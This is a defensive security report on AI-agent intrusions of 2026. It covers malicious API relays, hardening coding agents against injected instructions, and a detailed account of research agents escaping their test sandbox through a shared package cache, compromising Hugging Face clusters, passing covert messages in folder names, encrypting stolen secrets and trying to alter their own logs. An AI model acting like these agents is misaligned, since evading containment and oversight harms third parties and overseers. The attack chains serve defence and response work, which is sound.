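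The study also tested a filter on the user's side that blocks downloads from unlisted sites and installations of unlisted packages. It stopped every ordinary attack in the test and only 1% of harmless commands, but an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time. Digital signatures from the model companies would reveal altered replies but wouldn't stop a relay from reading secrets. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running relays inside sealed hardware that users can verify, a design that blocked all four attacks in the paper's tests. Relay operators would have to adopt this design, and dishonest operators have no reason to do so.

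*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found less tampering: it checked 3,332 replies from 20 relays and confirmed no inserted attacks. Four relays returned tool calls (requests for the agent to use a tool) that the researchers had explicitly disabled, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that users pay for) than the model company did for the same request.

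The two studies are compatible. Wu and colleagues chose relays with English websites, public prices and card or PayPal payment, and their requests contained no credentials to steal. Even if 2.1% of these relays altered commands, as in the earlier study, a sample of 20 would include no such relays about 65% of the time. A company should buy access directly from the model company or from a cloud provider it has a contract with. If it must use a relay, the agent should ask before running commands, and a separate go-between should keep other services' keys out of the agent's context.

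### Setting up a coding agent

Suppose a software company has an agent that reads customers' bug reports and fixes bugs in one product. A developer set it up on their own laptop, so it has all the developer's access. It can change 30 repositories, administer the live cloud account and publish six packages. It also has 12 add-ons that update themselves, and it can contact any website and run commands without asking for approval.

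The developer should start the agent in the usual way and list every file, environment variable, saved login and network destination it can reach. The agent's settings won't show all of these. For example, another program may have saved a cloud login on the laptop a year ago, and the agent can use that too. The developer should check each credential's permissions with the service that issued it.

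**The agent should have only the access its task needs.** This agent has to read one repository and propose changes to it, but it doesn't need to merge those changes into the main version of the code or publish packages. It can run its tests in a separate cloud account with no customer data. A go-between should hold the remaining keys.

The agent still needs the programs that build and test the code, so GitHub gives its agents read-only access to the programs on the machine and hides selected locations behind empty folders. Each task should also start in a new container. Anthropic warns that a hostile instruction saved in an agent's memory or project files will load again every time the agent starts.

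**A company should approve each add-on at a fixed version.** Someone should read the add-on's instructions as well as its code, because the ClawHub attacks were mostly in the instructions. The company can then keep its own copy and repeat the check before each update. It can't fix the version of a tool that runs on someone else's server, because the owner can change it at any time. Anthropic advises treating such tools as untrusted unless somebody reviews them continually, and trying them first with fake data. Even a trustworthy tool can bring in hostile text, such as when it fetches a stranger's file.

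**An agent should have outbound access only to the sites it needs**, because an attacker may be able to misuse any site it can reach. The agent in this example needs the go-between, the model and the company's package cache. Claude Cowork, for example, had to be able to contact Anthropic's own service. A researcher showed that a hostile file could make Claude upload the user's documents there with the attacker's key, which put them in the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by letting through only requests that carried the session's own token. Go-betweens should likewise reject any key they didn't add themselves.

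**A person should approve a few serious actions, in this case merging code, publishing a package and changing anyone's permissions.** Asking about every command works badly. Claude Code users approved about 93% of its requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the requests multiplied. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. When Anthropic isolated the agent and let it work freely inside those limits, the number of requests fell by 84%.

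The confirmation has to come from outside the agent, because a hostile instruction could otherwise get the agent to approve its own request. GitHub holds an agent's proposed changes until the agent has finished, then checks that each is of a permitted type, limits their number and removes any secrets. This leaves a reviewer with a few finished changes to read.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | Developer's laptop | New container for each task |
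| Repositories | Can change 30 | Can read one and propose changes to it |
| Cloud access | Administrator of the live account | One-hour access to a test account |
| Package registry | Can publish six packages | Can download through the company's cache |
| Add-ons | 12, updating themselves | 3, at fixed versions |
| Outbound access | Any website | Go-between, model and package cache |
| Actions that need a person | None | Merging, publishing and changing permissions |

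Suppose a bug report contains a hidden instruction to collect every credential and publish an altered package, and the agent follows it. Before the changes, the attacker gets the live cloud account and can reach the customers who install any of the six packages. After the changes, the agent finds only placeholder credentials, has no permission to publish and can't contact the attacker's server.

The agent can still propose a change with a hidden flaw. The reviewer may miss it, especially in a long change, so the company should ask the agent for short ones. The build pipeline mustn't give the company's credentials to unreviewed code, whether it comes from the agent or a stranger. Otherwise, the agent could use its code to get back the keys it had just lost.

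A team that can't do all this at once should first remove the cloud administrator key and the publishing token, which takes a few minutes and eliminates the worst outcomes. Setting up the go-between and the list of permitted sites takes longer, and some tasks will fail at first because the list is missing a site they need.

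## Running a platform that opens strangers' files

A model-hosting platform has to open whatever its users upload, whereas a company can refuse to load an unfamiliar dataset. The platform reads a file to extract the first rows for a preview, reads the whole file to convert it to another format, and runs strangers' code to host their applications. Nobody can check all of this by hand, and scanners miss some hostile files.

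The operator should therefore assume that an intruder will eventually take over a worker, one of the programs that open the files. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that browser makers have long made a similar assumption. In a good design, someone who takes over a worker can do little more than spoil the preview of their own file. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went from a preview worker at Hugging Face to administrator rights over whole clusters, which was possible only because several protections were missing.

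### Parsers that read only the uploaded data

Hugging Face's software already blocked some dangerous requests. Hatagale reports in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the agents first tried to make a worker fetch data from the cloud provider's metadata service, which issues machine credentials. A check on remote addresses blocked the request, so the agents turned to the worker's own files.

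A stricter parser would let a file refer only to other files in the same dataset and would treat every text field as plain text. This would have closed both flaws the agents used to get in. However, legitimate datasets that keep their data elsewhere would have no preview until their owners reorganised them.

The operator can't rely on the parser alone, though. OpenAI reports that on 11 July the agents also found a way to make a worker return a small piece of its own memory. Rules about references don't prevent that kind of leak, and any passwords the worker is using will be in its memory.

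### A new virtual machine for each job

Hugging Face ran its workers in containers. Containers on one machine share that machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI used a publicly known kernel flaw to get from a container to the machine underneath. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so to escape, an intruder also needs a flaw in the software that simulates the computer. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code from its models.

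The platform should delete each virtual machine when the job ends. At Hugging Face, this wouldn't have prevented the first theft of passwords, which took three minutes. But it would have removed the program the agents left on each worker to collect new commands, forcing them to break in again for every job.

They might well have done so. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), a study of files the agents left in two public repositories, reports that the agents attacked six copies of one program within six minutes and got the same result each time. Deleting machines makes an intrusion slower and easier to notice, but an intruder willing to repeat the work can continue.

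The main drawback is the time each virtual machine takes to start. If a platform makes two million previews a day, each in a new virtual machine that takes one second to start, startup adds about 556 hours of machine time a day, equivalent to 23 virtual machines running around the clock. If the platform saves finished previews and 80% of requests are for a saved one, that falls to about five. The platform can also start some machines in advance so that users don't notice the delay. The extra second matters even less for large files, which take much longer than that to convert.

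### Nothing to steal inside the worker

The first file the agents read at Hugging Face contained the worker's passwords because the platform passed them to the worker as environment variables. Every program the worker starts normally gets a copy of these variables.

A worker that makes previews needs no passwords or network connection if a separate program fetches the dataset, places it in the virtual machine and collects the finished rows. With this setup, all three of the agents' tricks with files would have shown them only their own data and some ordinary software.

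The program that collects the rows has to treat them as hostile too, since an intruder may control the worker that sent them. It should accept only plain values, up to a fixed size. Developers will have to split existing software in two, which could take weeks if the worker also queries an internal database. For very large datasets, the fetching program should copy only the part that the preview needs.

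Workload identity doesn't replace this separation, because an intruder who controls the worker can also request its tokens. The identity should belong to the program that fetches the data.

### Machine credentials and cluster rules

In July the agents got the machine's own credentials from the metadata service. According to noze, they could use these to ask the cluster for tokens belonging to other programs. trackr.live reports that they obtained one for the storage driver, which attaches disks to workloads. The driver's account could start programs anywhere in the cluster.

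*Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2023) had publicly described this route more than three years earlier.

Blocking the metadata service would have broken the chain at its first step. The service is harder to block on an AI platform because, as Microsoft notes, AI workloads have legitimate reasons to call it. An operator can spend a few weeks recording which programs call it, give those programs another source of credentials, and then block the address for everything else. The operator also has to keep workers off the machine's own network connection, because a program that shares it may get around the block.

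The cluster can also refuse to start dangerous programs, using a check called admission control to reject requests that break the operator's rules. Hatagale reports that no rule at Hugging Face rejected programs with full privileges or access to the machine's own files. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* credits Hugging Face with openly admitting both this gap and the storage driver's excessive permissions. Delinea sells access-management software that addresses these kinds of mistakes.

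Some programs, including storage drivers and many monitoring tools, need high privileges and therefore exceptions to the admission check. Each exception should name the exact program and the part of the cluster where it may run. If an exception covers everything the storage driver's account starts, anyone who steals that account's token can use the exception too. The operator should also check which ordinary programs can read the cluster's stored secrets, because those programs would pass the admission check.

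HiddenLayer found that the agents gained full control of a machine by three separate routes within a few hours. Closing one route would probably have delayed the agents without stopping them, which is a good reason to use both protections.

### Separate clusters and a short list of destinations

Giving each cluster on Hugging Face's connecting service its own credential would mean managing about 54 instead of one. Software can create and replace them automatically, and the extra work is small compared with rebuilding several clusters after an intrusion. But the operator shouldn't store them all in one place, the way Hugging Face stored 136 of its keys.

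The VPN key was one of the 136. Tailscale, which makes the VPN, says workload identity and safer defaults could have reduced the risk. Suppliers rarely suggest that their own default settings could have been safer, though Tailscale also offers workload identity.

A worker that needs a network connection should be able to reach only a short list of destinations. Blocking known bad sites wouldn't have helped in July, because the agents used public services with good reputations and switched to another when one stopped working. The network has to enforce the list, since an intruder who controls the worker can switch off any check in the worker's software.

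The intruder also mustn't be able to change the list. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI used stolen credentials to create load balancers, which accept connections from the internet and pass them to machines inside. OpenAI has since added controls against this. It has also put two independent layers of network limits around risky workloads, one at the virtual machine and one at the cluster, though having two helps only if one stolen account can't change both.

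The usual drawback of a short list is broken previews. When a dataset refers to images on another website, the user sees links instead of pictures unless the separate fetching program downloads the images first.

An operator can test each layer with harmless files on its own system:

| Layer | Test | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Upload one dataset that refers to a harmless marker file on the worker, and another with a small sum written as a template | The preview rejects the first and shows the second as text, without working out the sum |
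| Virtual machine | Leave a file and a running program behind, then start another job | The new job finds neither |
| Secrets | Run a secret scanner on everything a program in the worker can read, including its settings | The scanner finds no credentials |
| Metadata service | Request machine credentials from a temporary worker | No reply arrives |
| Cluster rules | Ask to start a program with full privileges, using the worker's account and then the storage driver's | The cluster refuses both times |
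| Separate credentials | Use one cluster's credential on another cluster | The second cluster rejects it |
| Outbound access | As the worker's administrator, try to contact a test site by its name and by its numerical address | The test site receives nothing |

These tests need repeating after each change to the platform. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes, each harmless alone, can combine over a few days to open a gap. It is building tools that use its own models to repeat such tests regularly. A small operator can get much of the benefit by running the tests in the table automatically every night.

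### Datasets and applications as an intruder's tools

Intruders can abuse a platform without exploiting a flaw, by using it as any customer would. OpenAI's agents sent commands to the workers through a public dataset and stored stolen files in public repositories. HiddenLayer studied two of these repositories and catalogued 544 objects from less than nine hours of activity.

Those repositories were public at the time. They contained a cloud credential that was valid for several more hours and a database password that never expired. Another attacker could have used either one without breaking into anything.

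Taking the repositories down didn't remove every copy of the files. Hugging Face had sent them to VirusTotal, an outside malware-checking service, where researchers with a subscription could still get them. That check is normally sensible, but a platform should scan public files for credentials before sharing them. It could also send only a file's hash first, though a hash identifies only malware that someone has already reported.

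Scanning for stolen data works less well. The agents took a private 16-megabyte archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Encrypted data looks much like compressed data, which is common in datasets, so a platform that blocked every file it couldn't read would block many honest users.

Limits on behaviour are more promising. A worker that checks for commands every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day, and 41 workers would make about 708,000. A preview worker doesn't need to keep rereading a small dataset that it isn't processing. The platform can give each job access to only one dataset at one revision, which would have cut off this channel.

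Hosted applications can also work as relays. On 26 May the agents published a relay on Spaces and used it for a web search about five minutes later. A person reviewing new applications the next morning would have been too late to prevent this. In July the agents used another relay on the platform when a direct connection failed, according to noze.

A relay running as an application on the platform can bypass another company's list of permitted sites. If the company lets its machines download models from the platform, and applications share the same web address, those machines can reach any site through the relay. The platform should serve applications from a separate address so that companies can permit downloads and block applications.

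The platform can also let each application contact only the sites that its owner has listed. An application that sends text to one model provider needs only one entry. This restriction would block the relays that some honest developers publish to help web pages load data from other sites, unless the platform gave them special permission.

The owner should have to log in with a second factor to change an application's list. Otherwise, anyone with a leaked token could turn any application into a relay. The same rule makes sense for making a private repository public. Automated jobs rarely need to do either, so this should inconvenience few people.

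Uploading is harder to protect because many legitimate automated jobs do it with only a token. An owner who always publishes from the same build pipeline could have the token rejected everywhere else. A general rule against unfamiliar locations would block too many legitimate uploads, since cloud jobs regularly change addresses. Scanning for leaked tokens and revoking them is the better general protection.

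Code sandbox providers have a related problem when a customer publishes an application that runs anyone's code, as the Modal customer did. Providers could test whether a new public application runs code without a login, then warn the owner or keep the application private until the owner confirms that they want to allow this.

### Limits on new accounts

Limits on new accounts do little against an intruder with a stolen token, or against one that keeps trying for hours, as Claude Mythos 5 did at PyPI.

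Delays and approvals also burden honest users, who choose these platforms partly because they can publish a dataset right away without asking anyone. Suppose 5,000 people join each day and five of them are intruders. If new accounts must wait a day before publishing, the rule delays 4,995 honest people, while the intruders can wait or find a leaked token. If the platform instead blocks only very frequent uploads and outbound access for applications on new accounts, perhaps 100 of the newcomers will notice.

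The second policy looks better because it limits the features that intruders find useful and leaves ordinary publishing alone. The platform can lift the limits when someone explains what they need, as long as a person reads the explanation, because an agent can write a convincing one. Previews should isolate files from old and new accounts in the same way, since an old account may be stolen.

### Services that every job shares

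Isolating each job does little good if all the jobs can write to the same service. OpenAI gave each test its own container, but the tests shared the Artifactory package cache, which could reach the internet. Horatau calls this a classic failure of isolation. On 9 July an agent gained full control inside its test's virtual machine, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked it from the internet until it got out through the cache.

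The cache also let the agents communicate. In May they left notes in files, using a credential that OpenAI had given them for downloading packages. In July, after OpenAI had tightened access, they put messages in the names of folders instead. To make a cache truly read-only, an operator has to make sure that no request from one job leaves anything another job can see, including a folder name.

In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight the agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw.

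JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security. JFrog reports that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Quick repairs help once other attackers can learn of a flaw, but not against flaws that nobody has found yet. The operator therefore also has to limit what an intruder gains by taking over the cache.

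JFrog's Artifactory 7.161.15 fixes eight flaws that OpenAI is credited with finding, according to ToolsLib (2026). JFrog updated its cloud customers' systems, but companies that run their own copy have to install the new version. In the release notes, JFrog warns that several of the flaws could be combined into a critical attack when anonymous access is on. This setting, which lets people use the cache without logging in, is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it on live systems.

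At OpenAI the agents obtained tokens and read stored files without logging in, so the setting, or an equivalent, was probably on. Turning it off requires little more than giving each job its own credential. That wouldn't stop every attack, since JFrog also lists a critical flaw that could let someone bypass the login and become an administrator.

OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from this research environment. Its riskiest workloads now have no direct or indirect internet access and can use only a service that holds saved copies of web content. Other workloads may fetch live pages through that service, but only with case-by-case approval. This is less convenient for researchers, since a job that needs an unsaved page will fail or have to wait for approval.

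A platform with less dangerous workloads could split its package cache in two. One program, which jobs can't contact, downloads approved packages from the internet and copies them into a store. Jobs can read the store, but the store has no internet access. An intruder who takes over the store gets copies of some public packages but can't get any further, provided the store holds no credentials for other systems. Jobs wouldn't get new packages until the next update, which fits the practice of waiting a few days before using new releases.

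The intruder could still alter stored packages that other jobs will run. Each job therefore needs to check packages against hashes obtained from outside the store, and each customer should have a separate store. The same precautions suit other shared services, such as those that save finished previews or collect logs.

### What Hugging Face has changed

Hugging Face listed its first changes in its notice of 16 July. It had replaced credentials, closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and introduced stricter admission rules on its clusters.

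ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) summarises the fuller list of changes in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026). The dataset software no longer evaluates templates in users' settings, and no workload can reach the metadata service. Each cluster has its own credentials, and the connecting service no longer gives its full list of clusters to a single temporary client.

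Hugging Face also rebuilt its compromised core clusters from scratch. It replaced keys even for clusters that the agents hadn't entered directly, and it moved to workload identity where it still used stored keys. It now flags tokens used from an unexpected place.

These changes deal with most of the steps that took the agents from one worker to several clusters. Neither the notice nor ZenML's summary mentions a separate virtual machine for each job or new limits on accounts, hosted applications or public datasets. Hugging Face may have added these without announcing them. If it hasn't, another intruder with a leaked write token could probably still use public datasets to store tools and pass messages, though not to control workers that no longer run its commands.

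Hugging Face's security contact file also includes a note to AI agents that CyberGym is publicly available on GitHub, so there is "no need to hack us". The note probably wouldn't have deterred the agents in July, because they were looking for private solutions and information about the scorer.

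## Detecting and answering an automated intruder

Confining an intruder to one worker gives a platform more time, but someone still has to notice the intruder and lock it out. The owner of a leaked key has to do the same, and in the best-documented cases owners had between a few minutes and about half a day.

### How fast intruders moved

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026), by two employees of the cloud security vendor Sysdig, describes the fastest of these cases. According to Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS*, the attack began on 28 November 2025 with keys left in public storage, next to reference data for AI models. The keys belonged to a user with permissions on Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs. The attacker used them to gain full administrator rights in under ten minutes. *AI-Driven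 Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the attacker also took control of 19 identities in the account and used its AI models and graphics processors.

*AWS intruder pulled off AI-assisted cloud break-in in 8 mins* quotes Sysdig's researchers, who think a language model wrote the attacker's code. They point to invented account numbers and references to repositories that don't exist. People rarely invent account numbers, so this is good evidence that the attacker used AI. It doesn't show how much time the AI saved, since an experienced person with a prepared script might have been as quick.

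OpenAI's agents needed much longer to become administrators at Hugging Face, although there were hundreds of them:

| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS account, November 2025 | First access with the leaked keys | Administrator rights | Under 10 minutes |
| Hugging Face, 11 July | A worker reveals its settings | Agents share the credentials | 26 minutes |
| Hugging Face, 11–12 July | First command on a worker | Administrator or machine-level access in several clusters | Under 13 hours |
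| OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | Agents read 956 stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | Staff begin stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The AWS attacker started with a key that already had near-administrator rights, whereas the agents had to find two unknown flaws and several more credentials. An intruder's speed seems to depend at least as much on what the first credential gives access to as on who is using it. Narrow permissions can therefore give responders hours instead of minutes to act.

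Ten minutes is too short for most people to read an alert, log in and decide what to do, so software has to take the first step. It can suspend a preview worker's credential with almost no disruption, because the platform can start another worker. A person should decide whether to suspend the key to a payment system, because doing so could be very disruptive. The owner can decide in advance which credentials software may suspend without asking.

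Automating much more than this is risky for now. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake, while a defender's agent could shut down the company's own systems.

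### A dramatic shift or familiar attacks?

OpenAI calls groups of attacking agents "a dramatic shift in offensive attacker capability", based on one incident that it studied in detail. The agents found previously unknown flaws, shared them and combined them into longer attacks. But they ran without the usual safeguards, mostly on an unreleased model, and some had far more time to reason than OpenAI's customers can buy. The incident shows what strong models can do in unusual conditions, not necessarily what criminals are doing. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to catch up soon.

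In November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combined tools built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Some attacks caused outages, and others gave the attackers a foothold for later (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

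The NCSC describes the agents as noisy and easy to detect. It relies on incidents reported by organisations in several sectors, which is broader evidence than OpenAI's. But organisations can report only the attacks they notice, so quiet agents would be missing from the sample. The NCSC also warns that future tools may be stealthier.

Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts hadn't yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. This is compatible with the November reports, because the attacks they described used old weaknesses.

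On 1 December the NCSC expressed greater concern in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which had no deliberately planted flaws, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that one model broke in on every run and that the NCSC now considers risk assessments from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

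OpenAI and the NCSC disagree less than their wording suggests. OpenAI's report and the NCSC's December assessment describe what the best models can do, while the November finding describes what attackers did with cheaper ones. OpenAI also accepts that agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and recommends the same basic controls as the NCSC. The November finding is probably the better guide to the attacks most companies will face this winter, but the exercise is a good reason not to assume that next year's attacks will be as easy to notice.

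### Signals worth an alarm

Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, has matched each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules it already offered. Such rules detect behaviour, so they can catch an intruder who uses an unknown flaw. But matching rules to an attack afterwards is much easier than picking out the right alert at the time, so it helps to start with a few signals that rarely have an innocent cause.

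A stolen token is often used from many places within a short time. OpenAI's agents worked from many short-lived machines and sent requests through relays, whereas an ordinary build job usually runs at one cloud provider. Legitimate cloud jobs also change IP addresses, so the alert should trigger when a token is used from a provider or country that doesn't appear in that token's history.

A thief who finds several tokens usually checks first whether they work. Checking 14 tokens takes 14 requests for account details, perhaps sent within a minute from one address. Each owner would see one harmless request, but the issuer can see the whole burst. Security researchers also cause such bursts, but telling them apart from thieves matters less than it would for other alarms, because in either case a stranger has found the tokens and the issuer should revoke them.

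Another strong signal is the use of one machine's credentials on another machine. Cloud providers issue temporary credentials to a particular machine, and other machines seldom have a good reason to use them. At Hugging Face, the compromised workers uploaded theirs to a public dataset. An intruder can avoid this alarm by sending every request from the compromised worker, so the operator should also look for requests that the worker doesn't normally make. These include refused requests, such as the agents' failed attempts to list Hugging Face's stored secrets.

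Combining signals removes many false alarms. Suppose a platform has 1,000 workers and three kinds of alarm, each of which goes off by mistake on 1% of the workers each day, for a total of 30 false alarms a day. If the system calls a person only when at least two kinds go off on the same worker on the same day, it will make about two mistaken calls a week. Requiring all three would reduce this to about one every three years, but would miss any intruder who set off only two. These figures assume the false alarms are independent, but a faulty software update could set off all three kinds on every worker at once.

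### Placing honeytokens

A honeytoken is a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so an alert from one doesn't need a second signal to confirm it. Honeytokens work best where an intruder will look and staff normally won't, such as a worker's settings, a cluster's stored secrets or an old private repository.

At Hugging Face, a fake cloud key in the worker's settings could have raised an alarm hours before the agents ran their first command, if one of them had tried the key. One probably would have, since the agents tested other cloud credentials they took from workers.

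Each location should have its own honeytoken, so that the alarm shows which file or machine the intruder read. The honeytoken should have the right format and a tempting name, but give access to nothing. The alarm should go to whoever is on call, and the team should set it off occasionally to check that it works. The company's own secret scanner has to skip the validity check for honeytokens, or it will keep setting off the alarm.

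One honeytoken among many real keys may not be enough. Hugging Face stored 136 keys together. If it had added four fakes, an intruder trying 20 of the 140 keys at random would have had about a 46% chance of using at least one fake. With ten fakes, the chance would have been about 78%. Intruders don't choose at random, so they should be more likely to try a fake that looks like an administrator's key than these figures suggest, and will be less likely to try one that looks unimportant.

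An intruder who copies files without trying the keys in them won't trigger a honeytoken. Neither will one who uses a machine's own identity or makes new tokens with a signing key. Some intruders may recognise a fake, for example if all of a supplier's honeytokens belong to the same cloud account. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nobody has broken in.

A company's own coding agent may also pick up a honeytoken while looking for a way to finish a task, and the company would probably want to know. OpenAI is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems.

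### How the victims of 2026 noticed

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. A connection between several alerts revealed the break-in. The agents entered on a Saturday, but Hugging Face didn't lock them out until Monday. It has since changed its system so a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that the signals were there for some time before anyone acted on them.

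OpenAI had several chances to notice. The first came in late May, when the team that saw forbidden internet access also saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected something searching the research network for open connections. Responders traced the search to agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff knew the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and advised that it could continue.

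Agents had been administrators of the package service for less than a day when OpenAI discovered this on 5 July, only after their activity had overloaded the service and shut it down. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The information from May and June hadn't reached them.

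The alert of 19 July was about unusual requests made with the package service's cloud identities. It came early enough that a prompt response could have protected the 956 secrets the agents read later that day. These included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, which an intruder might use to interfere with future alerts.

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it still didn't know that its own agents had carried out the attack. It was asking only as a customer whether its data was affected. Willison points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already begun replacing. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account.

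The dates 27 June and 4 July were Saturdays, and 5 and 19 July were Sundays. The timing may be a coincidence, but agents run through weekends, when most office staff are off. A team that works 40 hours a week is on duty only 24% of the time, so a company without night and weekend cover will usually have nobody at work when an alert arrives.

The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did worse at detection. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, each affecting a different organisation. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing before it told them. It later wrote that none of the three had detected the activity, though it hadn't yet heard from the third when it wrote that. In one case, the model had tried about 9,000 targets before it got in, so even noisy activity can go unnoticed if it is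 spread thinly across many targets. By contrast, PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package involved in these incidents within about an hour, though 15 systems had already run it.

OpenAI now wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour. If the staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they have to pause the activity. A plausible explanation is no longer enough to let the agents continue, as it was on 27 June. A one-hour response would be too slow to stop an attack like the one on the AWS account, but it would have been fast enough to keep the agents from becoming administrators at Hugging Face.

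OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved that monitoring already knowing what the agents had done, so the next incident will be a fairer test. Normally only the company running an agent can read its reasoning, so Hugging Face couldn't have used this kind of monitoring itself.

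### The order of the response

Once an alarm looks real, the first task is to contain the intruder by cutting off the affected machines. Cutting them all off at once is best, because agents that share a message board can warn one another. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outbound access from the workloads involved and then restored it case by case. Disconnecting a machine is usually better than switching it off, which erases the contents of its memory.

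The next step is to revoke the credentials that the intruder could have read, starting with those that open other credentials.

Responders also need to preserve the evidence before anyone cleans up. Many of the machines in an automated attack exist for only a few minutes, so their logs have to be copied to separate storage as they are written. Nobody should be able to use a credential from the logged systems to change or delete those copies. The agents in OpenAI's tests sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records, though OpenAI found that these attempts never affected the logs its monitors use.

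OpenAI copied the agents' files from the outside storage account before removing them. Those files contained the Hugging Face credentials, so a responder who had only deleted the files might have missed the connection between the two incidents.

Responders have to undo any disguise before they can work out what the intruder took. OpenAI's agents encrypted some of the secrets they took from Hugging Face's clusters. In another case, they had a screenshot service turn a reply into a picture, then read cloud credentials from the picture. A secret scanner that searches only for text would miss the secrets in both cases. The intruder's scripts often show how to reverse the disguise, since other agents had to be able to read the results.

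The 14 Hugging Face tokens that began the attack may also have been missing their usual "hf_" prefix in the dataset, which would help to explain why no scanner had caught them. OpenAI writes that an agent "reconstructed" the tokens, and the agent's notes describe the "prefixed" versions as valid. Responders should search for incomplete credentials as well as whole ones.

A raw count of the credentials in the logs can also be too high. If 41 workers all upload the same database password, the logs contain 41 copies, but the company has only one password to replace. It helps to remove the duplicates and list each credential with its issuer, its owner and what it gives access to.

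Some of those owners will be outsiders, and they need a warning as soon as the responders recognise their credentials. Anthropic identified its three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday, three days later. The agents spent less time than that inside Hugging Face. The first warning needs only the time of the exposure and enough of the credential to identify it; details can follow. The warning should never include the whole credential, because that would create another copy to protect.

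The last step is to rebuild the compromised systems from clean copies. OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July, which fixed the known flaw and happened to erase the message board. But the people in charge didn't yet understand what the agents had been doing, and the agents soon got out again. Responders should keep the systems disconnected until they can explain how the intruder got in, what it was trying to do, and what would stop it from trying another way.

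### When hosted models refuse to help

Hugging Face had language models read the log of about 17,600 recovered actions, reconstruct the order of events, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. A person who spent one minute on each action would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, which run on their makers' computers. Safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands and malicious code, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company.

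Commercial model makers have good reasons for these filters. OpenAI found that its customer filters would have flagged its agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, and Anthropic concluded that its safeguards would have blocked what its models did in the three incidents. Both companies had turned these protections off for testing. They made these assessments themselves, after the event, but the incidents show what can happen without filters. Attackers could get past the filters too if users only had to claim they were investigating an attack.

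The NCSC reports that attackers use open models. Filters on commercial models don't affect those attackers, but they can delay an investigator during an emergency. Hugging Face doesn't consider this an argument against the filters, and has told the companies concerned about its experience.

A sensible compromise is for model providers to vet defenders in advance and give them fewer restrictions. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face joined OpenAI's trusted access programme for cyber defence after the attack. A company should apply before it needs the help, then test its access with the log of an old incident, since membership doesn't guarantee that every request will get through.

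A company should also prepare an open-weight model, as Hugging Face recommends, because trusted access to a commercial model can still involve sending live credentials to an outside company. A small company without suitable hardware could use ordinary software to replace the credentials in a log with labels before sending it to a commercial model. This works only for credentials the software recognises, so the company should first revoke all the credentials in the log.

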